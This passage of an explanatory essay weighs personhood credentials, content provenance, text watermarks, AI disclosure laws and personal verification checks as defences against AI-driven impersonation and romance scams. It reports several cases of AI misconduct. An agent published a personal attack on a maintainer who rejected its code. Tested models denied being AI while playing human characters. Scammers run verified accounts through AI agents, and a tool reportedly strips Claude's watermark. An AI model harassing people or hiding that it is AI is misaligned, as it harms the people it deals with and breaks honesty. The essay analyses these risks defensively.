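Adler and colleagues point out that many websites wanted only to make abuse unprofitable. If a fake account earns a spammer one cent, a puzzle will stop the spammer only if it costs at least a cent to solve. AI models can now solve many of the puzzles, and the models keep getting cheaper. Making the puzzles harder is a poor solution, because a good puzzle must be easy for all people but hard for AI, and fewer and fewer tasks are both.

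Other common checks have weaknesses too. A paid subscription burdens poorer users without stopping the most profitable frauds. Criminals can get virtual phone numbers, fake a selfie with a driving licence, or buy photos of real people holding up their passports. Live video is no longer reliable either. DiResta mentions an employee of the engineering company Arup who wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video conference with deepfakes of his finance chief and several colleagues.

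Adler and colleagues therefore rely on two things they think AI cannot do: pass as a person offline and forge advanced cryptography.

### From enrolment to use

Suppose Ana wants to join an anonymous online forum that admits only people. She first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that she is a person and that it has not already given her a credential. Her phone then creates two linked numbers. The secret key stays on the phone, and the public key goes on the issuer's list of valid keys. Each person may add only one key to the list.

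When Ana signs up to the forum, her phone proves that she holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the list, without showing which one. The forum learns only that she has enrolled, and the issuer does not learn that she has used the credential.

The credential also has to expire, or Ana has to show now and then that she still controls it. Otherwise, anyone who stole or bought it could keep using it indefinitely.

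The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, Ana could open three accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online, and three accounts per person do far less damage than a hundred.

Privacy makes lost credentials hard to replace. An issuer can record that somebody has used Ana's passport number to enrol without recording which key is hers. But if she then loses her phone, the issuer doesn't know which key to cancel, and if it gives her another, she may end up with two working keys. Making credentials expire quickly limits how long both will work.

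### One account per person without tracking

Ana's phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A physical version uses a thousand padlocks hooked together in a closed chain around a post. Every enrolled person has the key to one padlock. Ana goes behind a screen, opens hers, takes the chain off the post, closes the padlock again and brings the chain out. A doorkeeper then knows that she has one of the thousand keys, but not which one. The real proof does the same with arithmetic, using the public keys on the issuer's list in place of the padlocks.

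This alone would not stop Ana from coming back for a second account, because the doorkeeper cannot recognise her. So her phone also computes a pseudonym for each service from her secret key and the service's identity. The same key and service always produce the same pseudonym. Cryptographers call this pseudonym a nullifier, and earlier designs for digital cash used the same idea to stop people from spending a coin twice.

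Here is a toy version with numbers small enough to work out by hand. Each service has its own number, say 3 for the forum and 2 for an online marketplace. The phone raises that number to the power of the secret key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. If Ana's secret key is 5, her pseudonym at the forum is 13, the remainder when 3⁵, or 243, is divided by 23.

| Person | Secret key | Pseudonym at the forum | Pseudonym at the marketplace |
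|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Ben | 6 | 16 | 18 |

Ana gets the same pseudonym, 13, every time she tries to join the forum, so the forum can refuse her a second account. If it bans 13, she cannot return under a new name. Her pseudonym on the marketplace is 9. Even if the two services compare their records, the records will not show that 13 and 9 are the same person.

With numbers this small, anyone could find Ana's key by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that there should be no practical way to find the key. Ana's phone must also prove that it computed the pseudonym from a key on the list, since otherwise she could make up a pseudonym.

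The privacy covers only the credential. The two services can still link Ana's accounts if she gives both the same email address, or if her browser has settings that identify her.

### Ways to enrol

Cryptography can stop Ana from using one credential to open two accounts at the forum, but it can't stop an issuer from giving her two by mistake. Preventing that mistake depends on how the issuer enrols people. The table compares four enrolment methods, drawing mainly on Adler and colleagues and on DiResta.

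| Method | What the issuer uses | Who may be left out | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | A passport, tax number or other ID | The roughly 850 million people without official ID, including many refugees | Use a forged document, or documents from two authorities |
| Biometrics | A scan of an iris, face, palm or finger | People without the body part, or with worn fingerprints | Tamper with the scanner or fake the measurement |
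| In-person events | Attendance at a set time and place | People who can't travel or take time off | Get extra credentials from a dishonest organiser |
| Vouching by acquaintances | A record of who knows whom | Newcomers, dissidents and isolated people | Get a credential through each of several social circles |

**Government documents** are hard to forge if they have a chip containing data the government has digitally signed, as many passports do. Identity cards in some countries, including the United States, often have no such chip, so anyone issuing credentials online has to rely on photos or video, which AI can fake. Some developers have built software that turns an identity document into an anonymous credential, and British Columbia already issues something similar. But the state still decides who gets a document, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics.

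**Biometrics** have the advantage that nearly everyone has a face, fingers and eyes. But people cannot replace their irises if the scans leak, and facial recognition may become less reliable as their faces age. DiResta notes that failures of India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations. The public also has to trust the scanner. Publishing its design helps, but doesn't show that a particular device has no hidden flaws.

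**In-person events** can stop anyone from collecting two credentials if they all take place at the same hour, because nobody can be in two places at once. Adler and colleagues mention these "pseudonym parties" only in passing, as a way to start a network of vouching, so the table's entries on them are inferences from how such events would work.

**Vouching** requires the least personal data of the approaches DiResta surveys. One system, BrightID, looks for duplicate accounts by analysing an anonymous map of connections between users. But vouching depends on people knowing who their real friends are, and after weeks of friendly messages, the Bristolville man might well have vouched for "Shaw Goddess".

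Each method excludes different people, so a service that accepts several methods will exclude fewer people, but it will also let a determined cheat collect more credentials.

### World in late 2026

DiResta calls World, formerly Worldcoin, possibly the best-known private issuer. It uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's irises and convert the pattern to a code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person receives a credential called a World ID. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World. Some of Adler's co-authors worked at OpenAI, but their paper states that it does not endorse World's system or any other.

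By July 2026, more than 39 million people had joined World's network and an Orb had verified more than 18 million of them, according to Eightco (2026), which invests in World's cryptocurrency token. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* repeats the foundation's figure of more than 475 million proofs used. World had reported more than 450 million in April. If both figures are close to the true totals, people used about 25 million proofs in three months, or roughly one per verified person every two months.

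Eighteen million is three times the number of sign-ups World announced in July 2024, but only about one person in 450 worldwide. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), the company has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

World has had more success finding business partners. The table is based on World's April announcement and on Abrams (2026), *World launches World ID suite for banks*.

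| Partner | What the World ID is for | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Checking that a face on a video call is real | Generally available since October 2026, after a limited trial |
| Tinder | Showing a "verified human" badge on a dating profile | Available in some countries, including Japan and the United States |
| Docusign | Letting people who sign documents prove they are human | Partnership announced in April 2026 |
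| Banks and financial firms | Protecting accounts, staff and AI agents from impersonation | Launched in October 2026, with no bank named as a user |

World named the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck Funds among the "design partners" for its financial product. Jeff John Roberts (2026) goes further in Fortune's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, describing the firms as adopting the technology, with Orbs in their offices to enrol employees.

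In the Zoom check, World's software compares a signed photo from the participant's visit to an Orb, a live selfie from their device, and the video that other people on the call see. If all three match, the enrolled person is very probably on the call, so the check shows much more than that somebody once enrolled. The check might have exposed the fake colleagues if Arup had required it.

Roberts writes that the Zoom badge also shows people are who they claim to be. But the check, as World describes it, compares faces, not names, so it is more useful to colleagues who know the face than to strangers. It also doesn't check the audio. It would not help someone who only exchanges messages, because there is no live face to compare.

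### Credentials for AI agents

World also lets people delegate their proofs to AI agents, which can present them to other services. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* describes a demonstration in which World offered 500 hats through an online shop, with a limit of one per verified person. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. Someone who set up ten agents could still buy only one hat.

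A delegated proof shows only that a verified person has authorised the agent, not that a person is there. That can still be useful. DiResta describes an agent, MJ Rathbun, which offered code to the charting project matplotlib. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. The person who had set up the agent was hard to identify and never had to take responsibility. If the website had required a credential, it could have suspended that person and refused their other agents, even without knowing their name.

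Some of this is still a plan. The software company Okta, for example, intends to let websites check whether a person is behind an agent, but in April World announced only a waiting list for the trial version.

### Data-protection orders and European wallets

World's method of finding duplicates has brought it into conflict with European data-protection law. In *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024), the Bavarian data-protection authority, BayLDA, announced that it had ordered corrective measures. The order (BayLDA, 2025) requires the Worldcoin Foundation to erase iris codes that it collected through its European company between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024, if it still uses them for "passive comparison", which means storing them and comparing them with the codes of people who register later. The foundation must erase them within a week of the decision becoming final.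 BeInCrypto reported that World had appealed, arguing that the order dealt with outdated practices and that its current systems comply with the law.

The issuer uses passive comparison to enforce one credential per person. If World erased the codes and had no other way to recognise the people they came from, those people could enrol again. Cryptography can hide who somebody is, but an issuer must keep some trace of its users to detect repeat enrolments.

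*Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, reports that the company made a legally binding commitment not to resume work there until the Bavarian authority reached its final decision. According to Fintech News Singapore, authorities in Portugal and Hong Kong have also ordered suspensions. However, Adler and colleagues note that some governments have lifted restrictions on World.

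Yoti, another identity company, is removing its app from Spain while it appeals a €950,000 fine from the Spanish authority (Burt, 2026, *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*).

A European digital identity wallet could lead to a similar credential without a private company's iris scan. A wallet is an app that holds official credentials and can disclose only the necessary part, such as the fact that the holder is over 18. In 2024, Adler and colleagues listed the EU's wallet project among the efforts to build identity systems that reveal as little as possible.

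However, a wallet is not automatically a personhood credential. DiResta explains that a digital ID normally shows which legally recognised person someone is, whereas a personhood credential is meant to leave that out. To serve as one, a wallet would need to give each service a different pseudonym and hide the owner's activity from the government. Proving one's age without showing a birth date is not enough, because two services might still be able to recognise the same wallet.

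### What a verified account shows

World's badge on a Tinder profile is good evidence that a verified person connected a World ID to the account, but it does not show who writes the messages. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified dating account to an AI agent and have it run a romance scam. They write that a dating service could forbid this but would struggle to detect it, although an account active at all hours might arouse suspicion.

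The holder could also rent out or sell the account. If a service lets people use a credential any number of times, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people verify one account after another and pass them on to programs, much like the existing trade in solved CAPTCHAs. A limit on accounts makes each credential more valuable to its owner, who may then be less willing to sell it, though this is less likely to hold for someone who has little use for the credential and needs the money.

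Regular re-authentication makes selling a credential less convenient, because the buyer has to go back to the original holder. It doesn't help if the holder is willing to cooperate or has no choice. A trafficked worker in a scam compound is a real person and would pass any test of personhood. If a gang forced 300 such workers to enrol, it would control 300 genuine credentials from each issuer.

The credential therefore supports only the narrowest version of the conclusion that a person is there. It is almost no evidence that the person means well, although a service may already have banned some of the worst offenders, and it has no bearing on whether a statement is true. The Bristolville man's sister took bad investment advice from her real brother, and a credential would only have confirmed that he was a person.

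A credential makes people answerable to the service, which can suspend them. But its anonymity protects swindlers as well as dissidents, so holders are not answerable to a victim in the way a shop with a known address is. Adler and colleagues point out that someone harmed by an AI agent can sue the person behind it only if that person is identifiable, which a personhood credential alone does not ensure.

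A credential may even help a swindler. Adler and colleagues suggest that knowing another user is a person could "inspire greater trust", and a fraudster with a rented credential would benefit from that trust just as an honest user would. They also warn that a dishonest service could ask people to "re-authenticate" their credential to trick them into sending pictures of their identity documents.

### Raising the cost of mass deception

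The proponents' main reply is that a credential does not have to stop every liar, because limiting each person to a few accounts makes it harder to deceive people on a large scale.

This reply is strong when the deception depends on numbers. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on net neutrality, the rules on how internet providers treat traffic. If each credential had allowed only one comment, whoever was responsible would have needed about as many credentials as World's Orbs had issued worldwide by July 2026. The same reasoning applies to fake reviews, online votes and the supposed supporters who pressed Lasse Collin to hand over XZ Utils, since their influence depended on seeming to be several people.

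A romance-baiting scam depends less on having many accounts, because a single account can hold many private conversations. In the earlier scheme, each attempt brings in $100 on average, and a program can write all 300 replies for 30 cents. If a swindler rents a verified account for $50 and reaches 100 people before the service suspends it, the rent adds only 50 cents to each attempt. Even if the service suspends the account after one target, the attempt costs $50.30 and still makes money on average.

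Quick suspension is also unlikely in romance-baiting scams. Spam is obvious at once, but victims of these scams may have nothing to report until their money is gone.

A service could do more by limiting what each account can do. Adler and colleagues propose limiting activities as well as the number of accounts. Suppose a messaging service let each credential holder start conversations with only two strangers a month. A $50 account that lasted two months would then reach four people, so the rent would add $12.50 to each attempt. Schemes that bring in $5 per attempt would lose money, but the $100 scheme would still be profitable. All these dollar amounts are illustrative. Such limits would restore some of the protection people had when every reply took somebody's time, but mainly against low-value schemes.

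They would also work only on services that adopt them. The Bristolville fraud began with an ordinary text message and moved to Telegram at the swindler's suggestion. If one app limited conversations with strangers, swindlers would have a reason to move their targets to another app quickly.

### Privacy and gatekeeping

The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports critics' argument that a global identity system based on iris scans creates risks that cryptography alone cannot remove. For instance, even a perfect zero-knowledge proof does not stop an issuer from refusing to enrol somebody, or from changing its policies once millions of people depend on it.

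Adler and colleagues share several of these concerns. An issuer might secretly create false credentials or favour some services over others. People may also speak less freely if they merely believe a credential can identify them, and few users have the expertise to check that it can't.

An issuer may also have financial motives. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the foundation funds World's expansion by selling its own cryptocurrency tokens. Buyers presumably hope the tokens will rise in value as more people and companies use the system. This gives World and its investors a reason to promote World's credentials for purposes they do not suit, though it does not mean the credentials are unsound.

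The hardest problem is that a voluntary credential may not stay voluntary. So few people have a World ID today that lacking one is almost no evidence that a stranger is an impostor. But suppose that 95% of genuine users and 20% of impostors had some personhood credential. An impostor would then be 16 times as likely as a genuine user to lack one. If a stranger had seemed equally likely to be genuine or an impostor, learning that they had no credential would lower the chance that they were genuine from 50% to about 6%.

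Economists call a similar process unraveling. People with something good to show reveal it, so others begin to suspect anyone who does not. Adler and colleagues count this as an advantage in dealing with AI agents, because agents without an accountable owner would stand out. But a refugee without papers, or someone who refuses an iris scan on principle, would come under the same suspicion. The more useful the credential becomes for spotting impostors, the worse off honest people are without one.

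Adler and colleagues suggest that services could reduce this harm by asking for a credential only for additional features and leaving the basic service open to everyone. On a messaging app, however, the basic service is writing to people, so a romance-baiting scammer could still operate without a credential.

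## Can a record of origin or an AI label do the job?

A personhood credential is evidence about whoever holds an account. Other tools provide evidence about which key signed a message or file, how someone made it, or whether a particular AI model helped. They suit photographs and documents better than chat, and none shows that a statement is true. Laws in Europe and California now require many companies to disclose their use of AI, but swindlers have little reason to comply.

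### Digital signatures

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular message. Suppose a bank wants customers to recognise its emails. It keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. To sign an email, its software reduces the text to a number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even a comma. It then combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature. A customer's software uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the text.

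In a toy version, the bank publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. If an email's hash is 4, the bank raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The customer's software raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a fraudster changed the email so that its hash became 5, the remainder would still be 4 and would no longer match the hash. As with Ana's pseudonyms, real systems use far larger numbers.

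The customer also needs to know that the public key belongs to the bank. On the web, organisations called certificate authorities vouch for that. A stranger on a messaging app may have nobody to vouch for them. If "Shaw Goddess" had signed every message to the Bristolville man, he would have known only that one key had signed them all. Romance-baiting gangs often pass a victim from one worker to another and could pass on a key just as easily. The holder of a key can also sign text that a program wrote.

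### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, uses signatures to record the history of photos, videos and other files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit, a manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the system. The camera writes a manifest with details such as the time and device, ties it to the image with a hash and signs it. If the photographer crops the picture, the editing program can add a signed record of the crop. A newspaper can then check the signatures and read the history. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023.

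The manifest is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new image without it, and re-encoding a file or uploading it to most websites removes it too. The picture looks the same afterwards, but there is no longer any history to check.

A missing credential is therefore very weak evidence that a photo is fake. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of genuine photos and 1% of fakes still carry a camera's credential when they arrive in a chat. Finding a credential then multiplies the odds that a photo is genuine by five. Finding none multiplies them by 95 ÷ 99, or about 0.96, which hardly changes them.

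*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the only security the C2PA specifications promise is that software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. The paper argues that a sound system should detect a change to any part, and that different checking programs should always give the same result. It also criticises promoters of C2PA for overstating what the technology can do.

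*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that valid credentials can document how someone produced an image, but they do not verify that the event in it took place. For example, a swindler could photograph a screen on which a fake trading account shows a large profit, and the photo would still carry an accurate credential from the camera.

### Watermarks in text

A chat message has no manifest recording its history, so some AI companies watermark the text through its choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model builds text one word at a time, choosing from a list of candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "grey" and "overcast" are about equally good, and the model normally uses a random number to pick one. With a watermark, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers notice nothing,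 but someone with the key can check whether the text matches the choices the key would have produced.

A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose every free choice is between two equally good words and the key always selects one of them. Watermarked text then matches the key every time, while other text matches half the time by chance.

| Free choices in the text | Chance that unmarked text matches the key every time |
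|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | About 1 in 1 million |

A message such as "Haha same, did you sleep ok?" might contain only three free word choices, so even a perfect match with a watermark would be very weak evidence. Factual statements offer fewer choices. In Anthropic's example, only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so that word can't carry a watermark.

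Paraphrasing weakens the evidence in a longer text. If a passage has 20 free choices and someone rewords it so that half no longer depend on the key, about 15 will still match. Unmarked text has 15 or more matches about 2% of the time, so a service that applied this threshold to a million human passages would wrongly flag about 20,000. Changing one word can also spoil the match for the next few, because the method depends on the preceding words. A complete rewrite removes the mark. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, a developer has released a tool that he says can remove Claude's mark.

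Someone who has kept a whole correspondence can detect an AI label more easily than a filter that checks each message separately. Three hundred replies with three free choices each would contain 900 choices. Even if rewording reduced the matches to 60%, there would still be about 540 matches, far more than the 450 expected by chance.

But the recipient would also need a detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says its text detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. The detector identifies only Claude's text, so a swindler could avoid it by using another company's model, or a downloadable one without a watermark. Scam workers already use ChatGPT, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's marking efforts focused on images and audio rather than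 text.

A positive result would not prove bad intentions either. Claude's translations carry the watermark because the model chooses every word, so an honest stranger who used Claude to write in English would test positive.

### Files are easier to check than chats

All three tools work best on something that stays fixed long enough to be examined. An insurer that receives a photo of a damaged car can ask for the original file and delay payment until it has checked the credentials, and a company can do the same with a signed contract. The tools work less well in a chat, where messages are short, the other person expects an answer, and a human can pass the program's text on to the reader.

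| Tool | What a valid result shows | What happens when a person pastes AI text into a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a key approved the message | The signature is still valid |
| Content credential | The file's recorded history | The message has no manifest to check |
| Text watermark | A particular company's model was probably involved | The mark remains, but the message may be too short to test |

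### Europe's disclosure rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to disclose AI in several situations. *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the European Commission's non-binding interpretation of the article. Providers and deployers have different duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes.

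| Part of Article 50 | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of chatbots, agents and other interactive systems | Design the system to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it |
| 50(4) | Deployers | Visibly label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest |

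Article 50(3) separately requires deployers to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data.

The duty to mark output now also covers generative systems that were on the market before 2 August, whose providers had until 2 December to comply. Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first exchange is enough for chatbots in most cases. Where the risks are greater, as with AI companions that people may become attached to, chatbots should also give periodic reminders. A system must disclose that it is AI when someone asks, but the models that Gressel and colleagues tested never did so when told to play a human character. AI agents must also disclose the person they are acting for, which would help someone who needs to complain.

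However, the chatbot rule in Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction. It does not require a notice when a person properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it as their own message. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent. A correspondent who gives no notice could therefore be a program, or a person using one, without breaking this rule.

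The marks required by Article 50(2) do not directly help an ordinary reader. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* points out that software can read such a mark but a person looking at the page sees nothing. Article 50(4) requires visible labels, but it does not apply to private chat messages because they are neither deepfakes nor published text.

### The code of practice

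The European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code on 10 June 2026, setting out how companies can meet the duties to mark and label content. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply.

Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no single technique makes marking effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, the four qualities the law requires. The code therefore encourages providers to combine several. The law firm PLMJ lists signed metadata and hidden watermarks as the main methods, with logging as an extra. With logging, a provider records its model's output and can later check whether a text appears there. This could identify a distinctive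 paragraph, but a common message such as "Good morning, did you sleep well?" would match a great many conversations.

### California's laws

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies to the person who uses the bot. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, automated. It therefore covers a program that sells fake investments by itself, but probably not a worker who pastes in drafts written by a program.

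The companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that operate chatbots designed to meet people's social needs, but not to bots that only provide customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator must also give users it knows to be minors a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

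A third California law took effect on the same day as Article 50. It requires providers of large generative AI systems to mark images, video and audio, but not text.

### Why a swindler ignores a labelling duty

A romance-baiting gang that builds its own chat program and uses it on people in the EU would probably count as a provider under Article 50. Its fake photos would also need labels, because the exemption for personal use does not cover anyone who regularly earns money from the activity. But the gang is already committing fraud, and admitting that the correspondent is a program could ruin the scheme. Fines deter people the authorities can find, and a labelling rule doesn't help them find a gang in a foreign compound.

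*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) classes self-declared AI labels as conventional signals, whose reliability depends on social enforcement. In Donath's terms, leaving out the label is as easy as typing a false age on a profile. Even honest businesses have some reason to leave it out, since people feel less heard when they believe an AI wrote a reply. But these businesses have names, bank accounts and customers, so the threat of a fine can outweigh the temptation.

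The laws may still make fraud slightly harder. If mainstream models reliably disclose that they are AI when asked, a swindler has to get around that or use a different model. California's bot law also lets the state act against someone who passes off a sales bot as human, in addition to any charge of fraud.

### Badges and belief

A verification badge shows at most that a platform has checked who owns an account, but readers could take it as a reason to believe what the account posts. Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 748 and 2,041 participants (*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, 2019). For unfamiliar accounts, the badge had no significant effect on participants' willingness to share a tweet or act on it. Most participants could distinguish an authentic account from a credible statement.

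Those experiments predate the sale of badges. Twitter gave blue checks to authentic and notable accounts, but anyone can now buy one on X with a Premium subscription, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) explains. In the code the company released in 2023, the badge also multiplied the ranking score of an author's posts by four for followers and by two for everyone else. A buyer could therefore reach more readers even if the badge did not make anyone trust the account more.

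Bluesky introduced a more selective badge in April 2025. *Onions in the ATmosphere* (2026) found that Bluesky had verified 6,694 accounts, 85% of the total, while 19 other organisations, mostly news media, had verified the rest. People without a link to one of those organisations have to be notable in their field and region, so most private correspondents cannot get a badge. If everyone could get one, according to the paper, a badge would show only that an account belongs to its apparent owner.

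### Labels on true and false content

AI labels can make people doubt accurate information. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of UK adults. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated, and the rest saw the same text without a label. The label lowered ratings of the text's accuracy but otherwise had limited effects.

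Other results on labels are mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. It also reviews a study in which all ten label designs made people think that AI had generated or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

In the main experiment in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, labels on AI images reduced belief in the false claims that accompanied them, which is what supporters of labelling want. But the labels also reduced belief in true claims with labelled images, and people became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. An AI label is poor evidence about whether a claim is true, because an honest charity may illustrate a true statistic with an AI picture and a liar may put a false caption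 on a real photograph.

Warnings on disputed content can have a similar side effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. It also describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

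Signed records could mislead people in the same way. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that viewers may mistake a credible record of a file's origin for proof that its content is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says that how people respond when some files have such records and others don't still needs research.

### What a missing notice suggests

If most programs identified themselves, it would be reasonable to trust unlabelled correspondents somewhat more. Suppose 50 honest people, 40 programs run by law-abiding businesses and 10 programs run by swindlers write to someone for the first time. If none of the programs identifies itself, each correspondent has a 50% chance of being a person. Once the 40 business programs identify themselves, the chance for each of the others rises to 83%, because 50 of the remaining 60 are people.

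But the swindlers' programs remain, and they now make up 10 of the 60 unlabelled correspondents instead of 10 of 100. The chance that an unlabelled correspondent is a swindler's program has risen from 10% to about 17%, even though the correspondent is also more likely to be human. Someone who relaxes because a new friend has shown no AI notice would be doing so when the risk of meeting a swindler's program has gone up.

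## What can two correspondents check for themselves?

Credentials and labels depend on companies and laws, but people can also check some things themselves. The most reliable checks use something an impostor does not control, such as a phone number already in the reader's address book. They are good at showing who a correspondent is, but much weaker at showing whether that person means well or is right. Most also work best between people who already know each other, which puts honest strangers at a disadvantage.

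### Warranting theory

Warranting theory, which Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks introduced in 2002, predicts that people give more weight to information about someone they meet online when they think that person was less able to manipulate it. If a woman's own website calls her an award-winning architect, that should count for less than the same words on her employer's site, which somebody else controls.

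Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues tested this in *Self-Generated Versus Other-Generated Statements and Impressions in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2009), using made-up Facebook profiles of someone called Chris Smith. In the first experiment, 115 students each saw a profile on which Chris and Chris's friends suggested that Chris was either shy or outgoing. The students then rated how outgoing Chris was, from 1 to 5.

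| | Chris's own words suggest shy | Chris's own words suggest outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' comments suggest shy | 2.22 | 3.99 |
| Friends' comments suggest outgoing | 2.98 | 4.27 |

Friends' comments moved the ratings by about half a point on average, as the theory predicts. But Chris's own words, which Chris could easily have made up, moved them by about one and a half points.

Perhaps the students saw little reason for anyone to lie about being outgoing. The second experiment, with 125 students, therefore used physical attractiveness, which people have more reason to exaggerate. Chris's boasts did not raise the ratings at all, while friends' compliments raised them by about 0.2 points. The evidence for that small effect is weak. Its p-value was .047 in a one-tailed test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and would be about .09 in the usual two-tailed test.

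People therefore seem to follow the principle only loosely. It is better as advice if it is changed to refer to what a person really could not have manipulated. The theory is about what readers think the person could not have manipulated, but their safety depends on whether they are right. The FBI warns, for instance, that scammers have created fake profiles and pages of FBI staff to defraud people who had already lost money to a scam. Those pages looked as if an independent authority controlled them.

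### Five checks

An out-of-band check confirms an identity or a claim through a channel other than the one in doubt. The table compares calling back, the simplest example, with four other checks.

| Check | What a pass supports | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number known beforehand | The correspondent is who they claim to be | A few minutes | Someone has taken over the phone, or the real person doesn't answer |
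| A phrase agreed in advance | The correspondent is one of the few people who know it | One earlier conversation | People forget it, or reveal it to an impostor |
| An introduction by a mutual acquaintance | Identity and, to some extent, good intentions | A favour | The acquaintance hardly knows the person, or is also a victim |
| A meeting in person | A person is there | Travel and some physical risk | The person gives a false name, or did not write the messages |
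| A public record with a reputation at stake | Statements in that field are more likely to be true | Some research | An impostor borrows somebody else's record |

Calling back to check who sent a suspicious message works only if the number comes from somewhere other than that message. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who send texts and AI-generated voice messages, then ask almost immediately to move to an app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. If a known contact appears on a new number or app, the FBI advises confirming the change through a channel the two people have already used.

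**An agreed phrase** is useful when a caller claims to be a relative in trouble. The caller has to say it, because a frightened father who asks "Is the phrase 'copper lantern'?" gives it to the impostor. If a family picks two words at random from a list of 2,000, there are four million possible pairs, so an impostor has almost no chance of guessing the phrase. It is safer not to write it in a chat that someone might break into.

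*Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, suggests that people who haven't agreed on a phrase ask something only the real person would know, such as what kind of dog they have or where they spent last Thanksgiving. These questions need no preparation, but many people post pictures of their dog and their Thanksgiving dinner, so a less public memory would be safer.

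**An introduction** from an acquaintance is stronger evidence if the acquaintance has worked with the person for ten years than if the two met in an online group last month. Introductions can also spread a deception, because a victim who sincerely believes it, like the Bristolville man, can be very convincing. The people who impersonated officials asked their victims to introduce them to others. It makes sense to ring the acquaintance before relying on an introduction, in case someone else is using their account.

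A meeting shows that a person exists, but a romance-baiting gang could send someone other than the worker who wrote the messages. If the person can answer a question about an early conversation, that is some evidence that they wrote the messages, although a stand-in could have read the chat history.

**A public record** gives its owner a reason to be truthful because they could lose it. An accountant who lies to clients, for example, may lose their licence. But the impersonated officials had real public records, and these made the impostors more convincing. A reader has to confirm that the correspondent owns the record, usually by contacting the owner independently.

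### Why a familiar voice is no longer enough

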